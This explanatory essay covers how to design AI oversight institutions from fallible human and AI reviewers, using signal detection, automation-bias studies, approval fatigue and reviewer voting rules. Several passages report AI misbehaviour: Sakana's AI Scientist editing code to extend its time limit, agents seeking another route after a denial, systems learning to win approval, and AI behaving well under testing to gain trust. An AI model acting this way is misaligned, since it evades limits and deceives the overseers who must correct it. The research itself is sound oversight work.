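# Designing AI oversight when neither the human overseers nor the AI systems reason reliably

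## What an oversight institution must do when every reviewer can be wrong

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces or does, and objecting, correcting it or stopping it when something is wrong. An overseer is any person or AI system with that job. For example, a radiologist decides whether a suspected bleed that a program marked on a brain scan is real. An engineer reads the logs of an AI agent, which is a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself. A second AI model screens the agent's code before it runs.

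Lawmakers rely heavily on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. It also warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

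Overseers make two kinds of mistakes: a miss, which is letting through an unacceptable output or action, and a false alarm, which is blocking an acceptable one. People make both, often in predictable patterns, and AI overseers have their own patterns. Since no reviewer is always right, the practical problem is to arrange fallible reviewers so that few bad outputs get past all of them, without blocking more good work than somebody is willing to accept. An oversight institution is a lasting arrangement of this kind, made up of roles, rules, incentives and powers for checking AI systems. Examples include a hospital's audit routine, an AI company's release board and a regulator's inspectorate.

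### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon (1978) described the theory behind this way of thinking in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture in economics. As he explained, the classical model of rational choice requires a person to know every available alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how to value those consequences now and in the future, and compare them on one consistent scale, however different they are. Real people have partial information, limited ability to calculate, and no such scale, a condition Simon called bounded rationality.

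People whose rationality is bounded can still behave rationally. *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2006), an overview of Simon's work, stresses that Simon regarded most behaviour as rational relative to the person's goals, surroundings and capacity to compute. In this sense, a reviewer who reads a misleading summary sensibly can behave rationally and still allow harm by approving a harmful proposal.

Simon came to the idea through a puzzle in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two public bodies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims and were not fighting over territory, yet they quarrelled constantly about how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They could not, because nobody had a way to measure it and because they saw playgrounds differently.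 The public works administrator saw a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw a place for children to play with adult guidance. Simon concluded that when people cannot connect an organisation's goal to particular actions, they judge their decisions by some nearer goal that they can connect to those actions. Reviewers in an AI review office could easily come to judge their work by the number of proposals they clear, because that is easier to measure than whether they have let anything harmful through.

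Simon also described how people cope with their limits. One way is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. A reviewer who satisfices reads until the proposal looks all right. Another way is to divide a decision among specialists and connect their work through lines of communication and authority. Simon concluded that large organisations make sense only as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities" to understand and compute. Heukelom takes the central theme of Simon's whole body of work to be that people organise themselves to be more rational than any of them could be alone.

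Simon's view that organisations can help people cope with their limits may be too hopeful. He first worked it out in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) found surprisingly positive about how rationally organisations gather information and decide. An organisation can also fail to pass on a warning, or reward the person who ignored it, if its procedures for coping with human limits are badly designed.

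Reviewers' attention limits oversight more than anything else. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces at length, Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. A new department or computer therefore relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An AI assistant that attaches a four-page critique to every proposal fails this test if the reviewer still has to read the proposal. If the reviewer reads only the critique, the assistant passes, but the reviewer is then likely to adopt any mistake in the critique.

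### In what sense an AI system reasons imperfectly

Simon's lecture mentioned "the limited computational powers of men and computers." Computers have since become far more powerful, and AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the models' reasoning is still unreliable, in ways that make it hard to check.

AI systems have uneven abilities. A model that handles research mathematics may misread a simple diagram. It is fairly safe to assume that a human colleague who succeeds at hard tasks can also do easy ones, but a reviewer who assumes the same of an AI system will check too little on easy tasks that the system gets wrong.

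The errors are also hard to see. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that these systems fail more often through fluent output that conceals drift than through visible mistakes. A tired human analyst tends to leave traces, such as a gap in the argument or a hedge in the wrong place. A model can produce the same polished paragraph whether or not its reasoning is sound, so reviewers lose one of the cues they use to decide where to look harder.

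Framing can also change a model's answer, through the wording of the question or a hint about which answer the questioner hopes for. People have this weakness too. In a 1958 study that the Nobel lecture recounts, Simon and a colleague gave executives the same written business case and asked for the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organisation. AI differs mostly in scale, since a thousand copies of a model can all receive the same misleading sentence in their instructions.

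So replacing human overseers with AI overseers, or putting AI helpers beside them, does not remove the problem. It changes which errors occur.

### Oversight, control, and when the overseer steps in

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control, two terms that legal texts and standards often use interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as a programmed limit, a sealed test environment, or a person who must approve each action. They use "oversight" for work that either comes after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and that aims to detect failures, repair them, and give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight that aims to prevent failures needs some control to act through.

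Whether a person oversees a system or controls it can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe the line as a system that the inspector oversees, or describe the line and inspector together as one larger system, in which the inspector exercises control. The inspector rejects the same products either way. But under the second description, the inspector's mistakes are failures of the system, so anyone who tests the system has to test the inspector too.

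Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws a different distinction, based on whether a person's involvement could have changed the initial decision. If it could, that person exercises first-degree oversight. Examples are a doctor who weighs an AI system's diagnosis before choosing a treatment and a judge who receives a computed risk score before ruling. Second-degree oversight corrects decisions afterwards through reviews, audits and appeals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has both. Software makes most decisions to remove posts, and human moderators make a smaller number, so the moderators are first-degree overseers. The company's Oversight Board provides second-degree oversight by hearing appeals. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the partly automated system had removed.

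Full automation makes it harder to identify the first-degree overseer. When a bank's software refuses a card payment, no employee looks at that payment. The only people who influenced the refusal are those who set the fraud score above which the software refuses payments. Laux leaves it to be decided case by case whether such developers should count as first-degree overseers. There is a good argument that they should when nobody else influences the outcome before the harm is done.

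The two sets of terms do not match exactly. Laux would call a radiologist who must approve each AI reading a first-degree overseer, while Manheim and Homewood would count the radiologist as part of the control. But both distinctions show the same practical difference. Someone who acts before the decision can prevent harm but has to keep pace with the system. Acting afterwards allows more time and comparison across many cases, but it depends on the damage being reversible, as a fraudulent bank transfer often is and an unnecessary operation is not.

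Having a working switch is also different from having someone in a position to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the first technical control and the second institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to throw the switch.

### A review office with 1,000 proposals

Suppose an AI system sends 1,000 proposals, such as software changes, payments or loan decisions, to a review office. Of these, 50 are unacceptable and 950 are acceptable. One reviewer reads them all, catches 80% of the unacceptable ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the acceptable ones.

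The reviewer therefore stops 40 bad proposals, misses 10, and wrongly blocks 95 good ones. Review cuts the share of bad proposals among those that take effect from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of 865), a large improvement from one imperfect person. However, 95 of the reviewer's 135 blocks, about seven in ten, are mistakes. Bad proposals are rare, so even a modest error rate on good ones produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

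*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that shows how much an institution can achieve by telling reviewers to be stricter. In this framework, an overseer's performance depends on sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell bad outputs from good ones, and response bias, which is how readily the overseer calls an output bad.

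In a simple model, the reviewer assigns each proposal a level of suspicion and blocks those above a threshold *t*. Bad proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but some good ones look odd and some bad ones look innocent. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, blocking 80% of bad proposals and 10% of good ones implies that the curves' centres are about 2.12 standard deviations apart (0.84 + 1.28). With *t* measured in standard deviations above the centre of the good group, the reviewer blocks a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of good proposals and misses a share Φ(*t* − 2.12) of bad ones, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Lowering *t* always reduces misses and increases false alarms.

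| Threshold *t* | Bad proposals missed (of 50) | Good proposals blocked (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 (very lenient) | 29 | 10 |
| 1.64 | 16 | 48 |
| 1.28 (the reviewer above) | 10 | 95 |
| 0.84 | 5 | 190 |
| 0.48 (very strict) | 2 or 3 | 300 |

As review gets stricter, each additional bad proposal caught also brings more false alarms. Cutting the misses from 10 to 5 adds 95 false alarms, or 19 for each additional bad proposal caught. Halving the misses again adds about 44 for each. Whether the extra delays are justified depends on what the proposals do. They probably aren't for small customer refunds, but 44 needless delays may be acceptable to stop one bad change to a hospital's dosing software. The choice of threshold should not fall to whichever reviewer is on shift.

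To reduce both misses and false alarms, the office has to improve sensitivity. If better evidence or more time moved the centres of the two curves 3 standard deviations apart, the reviewer could get down to 5 misses with only 41 false alarms. A second opinion can sometimes help too, but Manheim and Homewood point out that further review makes up only for fallibility, not for a lack of the understanding needed to recognise the failure. If a reviewer has no idea what a bad proposal looks like, the two curves coincide, and blocking 10% of the pile catches 5 of the 50 bad proposals, the same as choosing at random.

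### The institution as the thing to design

The 80% and the 10% mostly reflect the job rather than the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that services loans and a human who reviews three hundred of its proposals a day, including the account freezes that turned out to be the problem. In an eight-hour day without a break, even a more conscientious reviewer would have an average of only 96 seconds for each proposal. The reviewer approved the freezes, lacking both the authority and the information to do much else. The paper treats those approvals as evidence that the oversight design had failed, and places the remedy earlier, where the agent had based its plan on an inferred attribute.

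Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) also advises organisations that deploy agents to assign oversight only when reviewers are given the time, training, authority and domain expertise to intervene meaningfully, and to build it into workflows at several levels. The brain-scan case from Gaube and colleagues shows why one level is not enough. A radiologist reviews the AI tool's flags on each patient, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. A drop in accuracy of a few percentage points could be invisible to someone looking at one scan at a time but clear in three months of records, so the safety officer can find a fault that even a careful radiologist would miss.

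Laux turns to institutions because of a different worry, that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and proposes design principles that start from distrust of the overseer. An institution can decide what evidence reviewers see, how many cases a day is too many, who sets the threshold, and whether anyone's pay depends on the answer, which individual reviewers usually can't.

An institution also needs to measure success by something other than whether a human is present. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. For the review office, this means counting misses and false alarms. False alarms are easier to count because people whose good proposals were blocked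 will complain. The 10 bad proposals that the office approved are mixed in with 855 good ones, and a random re-check of 100 approvals would find, on average, about one of them.

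## Why human overseers miss errors, and what improves their judgement

The reviewer in the earlier example, who read 1,000 proposals and approved 10 of the 50 bad ones, could have made each mistake at any of four steps: noticing something odd, understanding it, judging the proposal unacceptable, or acting on that judgement. The right fix depends on which step failed, since a longer checklist won't help someone who already knew the proposal was bad but didn't dare hold up a release.

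In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) name five bottlenecks in human supervision: limited attention and throughput, expertise-limited verification, limited counterfactual reasoning, biased and context-sensitive judgement, and plural and contested values. Limited attention mostly explains why overseers fail to notice errors. Failures to understand come from a lack of expertise and from the difficulty of counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if the AI did something else). Bias and disagreement about values affect the verdict. None of the five covers an overseer who reaches the right verdict but doesn't act on it.

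### Noticing

Programming gives the clearest evidence, because researchers can plant a defect and see whether the reviewer finds it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which passed the checks, in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

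A manager who tried to identify careless reviewers by their activity would probably pick the wrong ones. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people did those 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

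When an AI agent does something an overseer should notice, its output may not show it. In 2024, according to Data & Society, the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results could easily have missed that.

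Many agents therefore ask permission before they run a command or open a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who have seen enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without a close look.

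Developers reported these habits themselves, but other evidence supports their accounts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

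Human reviewers can do somewhat better when they know the work well, though even the best figures are low. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a scientist working with a team of AI agents through three real experiments. The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors the specialised agents introduced. Nobody planted these errors, so the count includes only those that someone eventually found.

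### Understanding

In one case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had shifted from a layered structure in the sample towards a hexagonal one, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were choosing what to measure. The agents were good at diagnosing problems from code and logs, but the scientist had the expertise to see that the results looked physically wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues found the same link with expertise. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an employer can't assume that the people who use agents most will oversee them best.

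Even experts struggle to review large pieces of work that they did not produce. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. This bottleneck, expertise-limited verification, is likely to worsen as agents become more capable.

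Counterfactual reasoning also fails when users don't know what a command will do. An agent may ask permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever code the script contains. To judge the request, the user has to imagine what the script will do to the files and what would happen if it didn't run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports to permission prompts that gave the user too little information, often just a command with no explanation of its effects.

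Overseers' understanding can also decline over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this to AI, which now does the work that overseers need to practise to stay competent. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the result a capability–comprehension gap, in which people perform better with AI's help but understand the work less well.

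Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the overseer's own abilities. They cite studies of declining skill, vigilance and critical thinking among people who rely on automation, and complaints from developers that supervising agents is stultifying. This makes skill loss plausible, but developers' complaints and early brain recordings of people writing essays are weak evidence about oversight. A more direct test would count how many agent errors the same engineers catch before and after a year of supervising agents.

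### Judging

A reviewer who has seen and understood the evidence can still weigh it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's advice even when it would help. Training staff to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but cause algorithm aversion.

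*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured errors of commission among members of the US public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification and then received advice, some of it wrong. The study counted it as automation bias when people abandoned their first answer for incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Neither rate is very large, but the design could not detect errors of omission, which matter more to an overseer who relies on an AI tool to flag trouble.

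The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and those who viewed AI more favourably also made fewer corrections.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance, which overseers often need to do before passing a case to somebody else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using hard questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, almost nobody declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect without removing it. Because the AI was always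 wrong, the experiments show how much damage bad advice can do, but little about how AI advice affects accuracy in general.

Evidence of algorithm aversion is more mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. People's stated opinions of AI advice are therefore a poor guide to how they will use it.

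In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how non-experts decide whether to believe an AI that knows more than they do, a judgement that many plans for overseeing advanced AI depend on. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In this study, the belief was that the AI was probably right, because the researchers told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

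In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They first gave an answer and a probability, then talked with an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, and gave a final answer. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

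The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with these research questions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even where it was wrong. This was also true of a later wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer.

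Confirmation bias is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because nobody in the randomised groups researched a question before seeing the AI's answer. A separate group of ten worked with web search alone and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, though ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Experts also thought only about 40% of the research questions would help a non-expert. Both models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are probably optimistic, because many of the people who caught GPT-3.5's errors did so by getting it to contradict itself.

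The tasks in all these experiments had right answers. In much real oversight, reviewers also disagree about what is acceptable, which is the bottleneck of plural and contested values. One moderator may see a cartoon about the police as satire while another sees it as abuse, and more time or training may not make them agree. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that people's values depend on context and change over time. An institution has to decide whose standard applies before it can count the errors that reviewers miss.

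### Intervening

An overseer who reaches the right verdict still has to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A tired reviewer may lack control over their actions, and one whose bonus depends on shipping on time may lack the right intentions.

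Knowing about the danger isn't enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who are more involved in working with agents probably both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review; hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Still, the result is evidence against awareness campaigns as a remedy. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

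*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come more from fatigue and pressure to deliver than from growing trust. A reviewer who denies permission in order to stop a whole plan may block only one way of carrying it out, because agents often look for another route after a denial.

### What tests show about the remedies

There is less evidence for most remedies than for the problems. Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies, including enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but report no trials of their own.

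The best-supported remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a device that makes people think as they decide, and *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work in which such devices reduced over-reliance. But everyone in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues gave an estimate first, and they still moved towards the AI's wrong answers. No group skipped that step, so they might have moved further without it. Someone who starts out only 55% confident in one of two answers has hardly any view of their own to defend, so judging first probably helps most when the reviewer knows the subject.

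It also takes effort, and *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) identifies sustaining that effort in real work as the challenge. An engineer can't write an alternative version of every change an agent makes. A less demanding form would be to note beforehand which files a good solution should change, then closely check any others the agent changed.

In Recchia's first experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They did better than the other half on questions where the model was wrong. Overall, they scored 73% against 69%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Ordinary explanations are riskier because they can increase over-reliance unless checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

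Planted errors, also called canaries, both test and train reviewers. If an office slips 40 known bad proposals into a reviewer's pile and the reviewer catches 32, the office can estimate the catch rate at 80%, give or take about 12 percentage points. That is far more informative than re-checking 100 approvals to find one miss, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes close to a trial of the training effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the tasks and the interface. Their confidence hardly changed, so they seem to have become better at checking but no better at knowing when they had failed. Alertness fades so fast that a planted error every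 few months would probably do little except measure performance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

The available figures on workload mostly count prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, cut permission prompts by 84%. This works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. *Options, Not Clicks* tested standing permissions with limits, such as access to one folder, and users granted these 3.5 times as often as they granted standing permissions in the ordinary system. Both methods demand less of people's attention, but neither figure shows that people then catch more of the remaining harmful actions. What reviewers examine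 may matter as much as how much they examine. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected line-by-line displays of changes were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action.

Cutting the workload can also leave reviewers with a long run of acceptable cases, and people find it hard to stay attentive when almost everything they see is fine. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists this as an open problem. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that paying reviewers to stay vigilant gets more expensive as failures become rarer.

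Practice without the system has the weakest direct support. The case for it rests on the finding that better programmers catch more defects and the reasonable assumption that people keep skills by using them. Nobody in these studies assigned some overseers to regular unaided work and compared how many errors each group caught. Hospitals or software firms could run that trial fairly cheaply, and it would be more useful than further surveys on whether people feel out of practice.

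### Himmelreich's case for deferring to the AI

*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most. Telling them to defer on hard cases doesn't work if they can't tell which cases are hard. Himmelreich says decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI, just as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would not resist the Sirens' song. If decision makers don't commit themselves, others may make the commitment for them.

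Himmelreich's premise has some support, since people who overrate themselves rely too little on accurate AI. But the argument fits confident experts better than uncertain novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that people without expertise rely on AI more heavily as tasks get more complex, often inappropriately. Marcoccia's participants also followed bad advice.

On accuracy alone, human review can do worse than approving everything. In the review office, approving all 1,000 proposals would give the right result on 950. The reviewer catches 40 bad proposals but blocks 95 good ones, and so gets 895 right. Recchia's first experiment had a similar result. Participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers but, judging by their overall score, ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 that it had right.

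But accuracy weights all mistakes equally. Full deference turns every error by the AI into a miss. The office's reviewer is worth keeping if a miss does more than about 2.4 times the harm of a false alarm (95 divided by 40). For Recchia's participants, the threshold is about 1.4.

This matters most when the AI's own errors are the danger. Deferring to the AI makes sense if it has a good record on similar cases, but someone has to compile that record without deferring to it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do safety research on other AI systems, where many tasks have no clear test of success. Human approval does not show that such work is correct, and systematic errors can go undetected until someone deploys a dangerous system. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve fluent work, developers treat the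 approval as success and train on it, and the next system gets better at winning approval. Overseers who relied on a record of those approvals would defer to the AI when it was least safe to do so. Even an accurate record would be misleading if an AI system behaved well under testing in order to gain trust.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for a middle position in which people may generally defer to a reliable AI but should watch for defeaters, meaning evidence that it is mistaken or working outside its domain. Recchia's participants had some ability to do this, as they moved about half as far towards the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. An AI that reports its confidence honestly could help them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an experiment with 110 people, participants made better final decisions when the AI's stated confidence tracked its correctness more closely,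 even though its accuracy was held at 66%.

Himmelreich's premise also supports a different commitment. If people mistake hard cases for easy ones, they should decide in advance which cases to check, whether or not they usually defer. A hospital could let staff follow the AI on routine scheduling, where the AI has a good record and mistakes are easy to undo, but require a pharmacist to test every change to the dosing software, however simple the change looks.

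## How the arrangement of several reviewers changes the errors that get through

A review office that can't make its reviewers much better can still have several of them check the same proposal. It then needs a rule for settling disagreements, and that rule largely determines which mistakes get through. The arithmetic is simplest if reviewers err independently, meaning that when one gets a proposal wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong too. Real reviewers often make the same errors, which reduces the benefit of using several.

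### Three decision rules

Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer misses a bad proposal, *f* the chance that a reviewer blocks a good one, and *n* the number of reviewers.

Suppose each of *n* reviewers independently misses a bad proposal with probability *m* and blocks a good one with probability *f*. If all of them must approve, a bad proposal passes only when every reviewer misses it, which has probability *m*ⁿ. The group blocks a good proposal if even one reviewer objects, which has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

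If any one of *n* reviewers can approve a proposal, a bad proposal passes unless every reviewer catches it. When each reviewer independently misses a bad proposal with probability *m*, the group misses it with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The group blocks a good proposal only if every reviewer does, which has probability *f*ⁿ when each blocks it independently with probability *f*.

If three reviewers decide by majority, the group errs when exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three err. The probability of a miss is therefore 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³, or 3*m*² − 2*m*³. Replacing *m* with *f* gives the probability of a false alarm.

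With reviewers like the one in the earlier example, who missed 20% of bad proposals and blocked 10% of good ones, the rules give these averages:

| Arrangement | Bad proposals passed (of 50) | Good proposals blocked (of 950) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 95 | 1,000 |
| Two, both must approve | 2 | 180 | 1,865 |
| Two, either may approve | 18 | 10 | 1,135 |
| Three, majority decides | 5 | 27 | 2,187 |

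The last column assumes that the office stops reviewing a proposal once its outcome is settled. When both must approve, for example, the second reviewer reads only the 865 proposals that the first approved. Under majority rule, a third reviewer reads only the 187 on which the first two disagree.

Each two-person rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a majority of three reduces both. A single reviewer could also cut misses to 5 by being stricter, but would then block about 190 good proposals, compared with 27 under the majority vote. In signal detection terms, the vote raises sensitivity. To match it, a single reviewer would need evidence that separated the centres of the two curves by about 3.2 standard deviations instead of 2.12.

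The two-person rules work better once reviewers adjust to them. If both must approve, each can be more lenient. Suppose each uses the threshold at which a reviewer working alone would miss 16 bad proposals and block 48 good ones. Together they miss 5 bad proposals and block about 93 good ones, which is half the original reviewer's misses with about the same number of false alarms. An office that adds a second signature without telling reviewers to be more lenient will block 180 good proposals.

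Appeals and audits work in the same way. An appeals desk that can overturn a reviewer's decision to block gives proposals a second chance of approval. Audits that can reverse approvals add a second chance to stop them. Few people ask for their approvals to be audited, so an office may end up offering only appeals. If everyone with a blocked proposal appeals, the office's misses rise from 10 to 18.

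### Majorities and the competence of their members

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to an essay the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his result. If voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the chance that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

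When reviewers vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding reviewers makes the majority less likely to be wrong. Adding reviewers has the opposite effect if each is more likely to be wrong than right.

A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide this danger, because most proposals are good and the reviewer may be right about nearly all of those. A later version of the theorem therefore requires voters to be right more often than not in each situation separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a judge must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

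People who review AI output don't always meet that condition. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed 61% of the silent defects. If three independent reviewers with that miss rate decided by majority, they would miss 66%. If all three had to approve, they would miss 22%. So where most reviewers overlook a type of defect, one objection should be enough to hold up the work, even though this causes more false alarms.

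Adding weaker reviewers can also make a group worse. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two new colleagues are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the newcomers can outvote the expert. The majority does better than the expert alone only if each newcomer is right more than 75% of the time. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Condorcet wrote repeatedly that the competence of the voters mattered more than any structural feature of the vote.

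### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

Engineers had the same problem with machine parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), John von Neumann studied how to build a dependable computer from components that sometimes fail. One method was to give three identical machines the same input and accept the result that at least two produced. If each machine errs independently with probability η, the majority result is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, the same formula as for three reviewers.

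Von Neumann calculated that a vote of three removes the most error, 9.6 percentage points, when the original error rate is about 21%. The office's reviewers miss 20% of bad proposals, so they are close to the point where the vote helps most. It removes less error with better reviewers, who make fewer errors to begin with, and with worse ones, whose votes contain too little information.

The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it gives the opposite of the correct count with probability ε, the whole arrangement errs with probability

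ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

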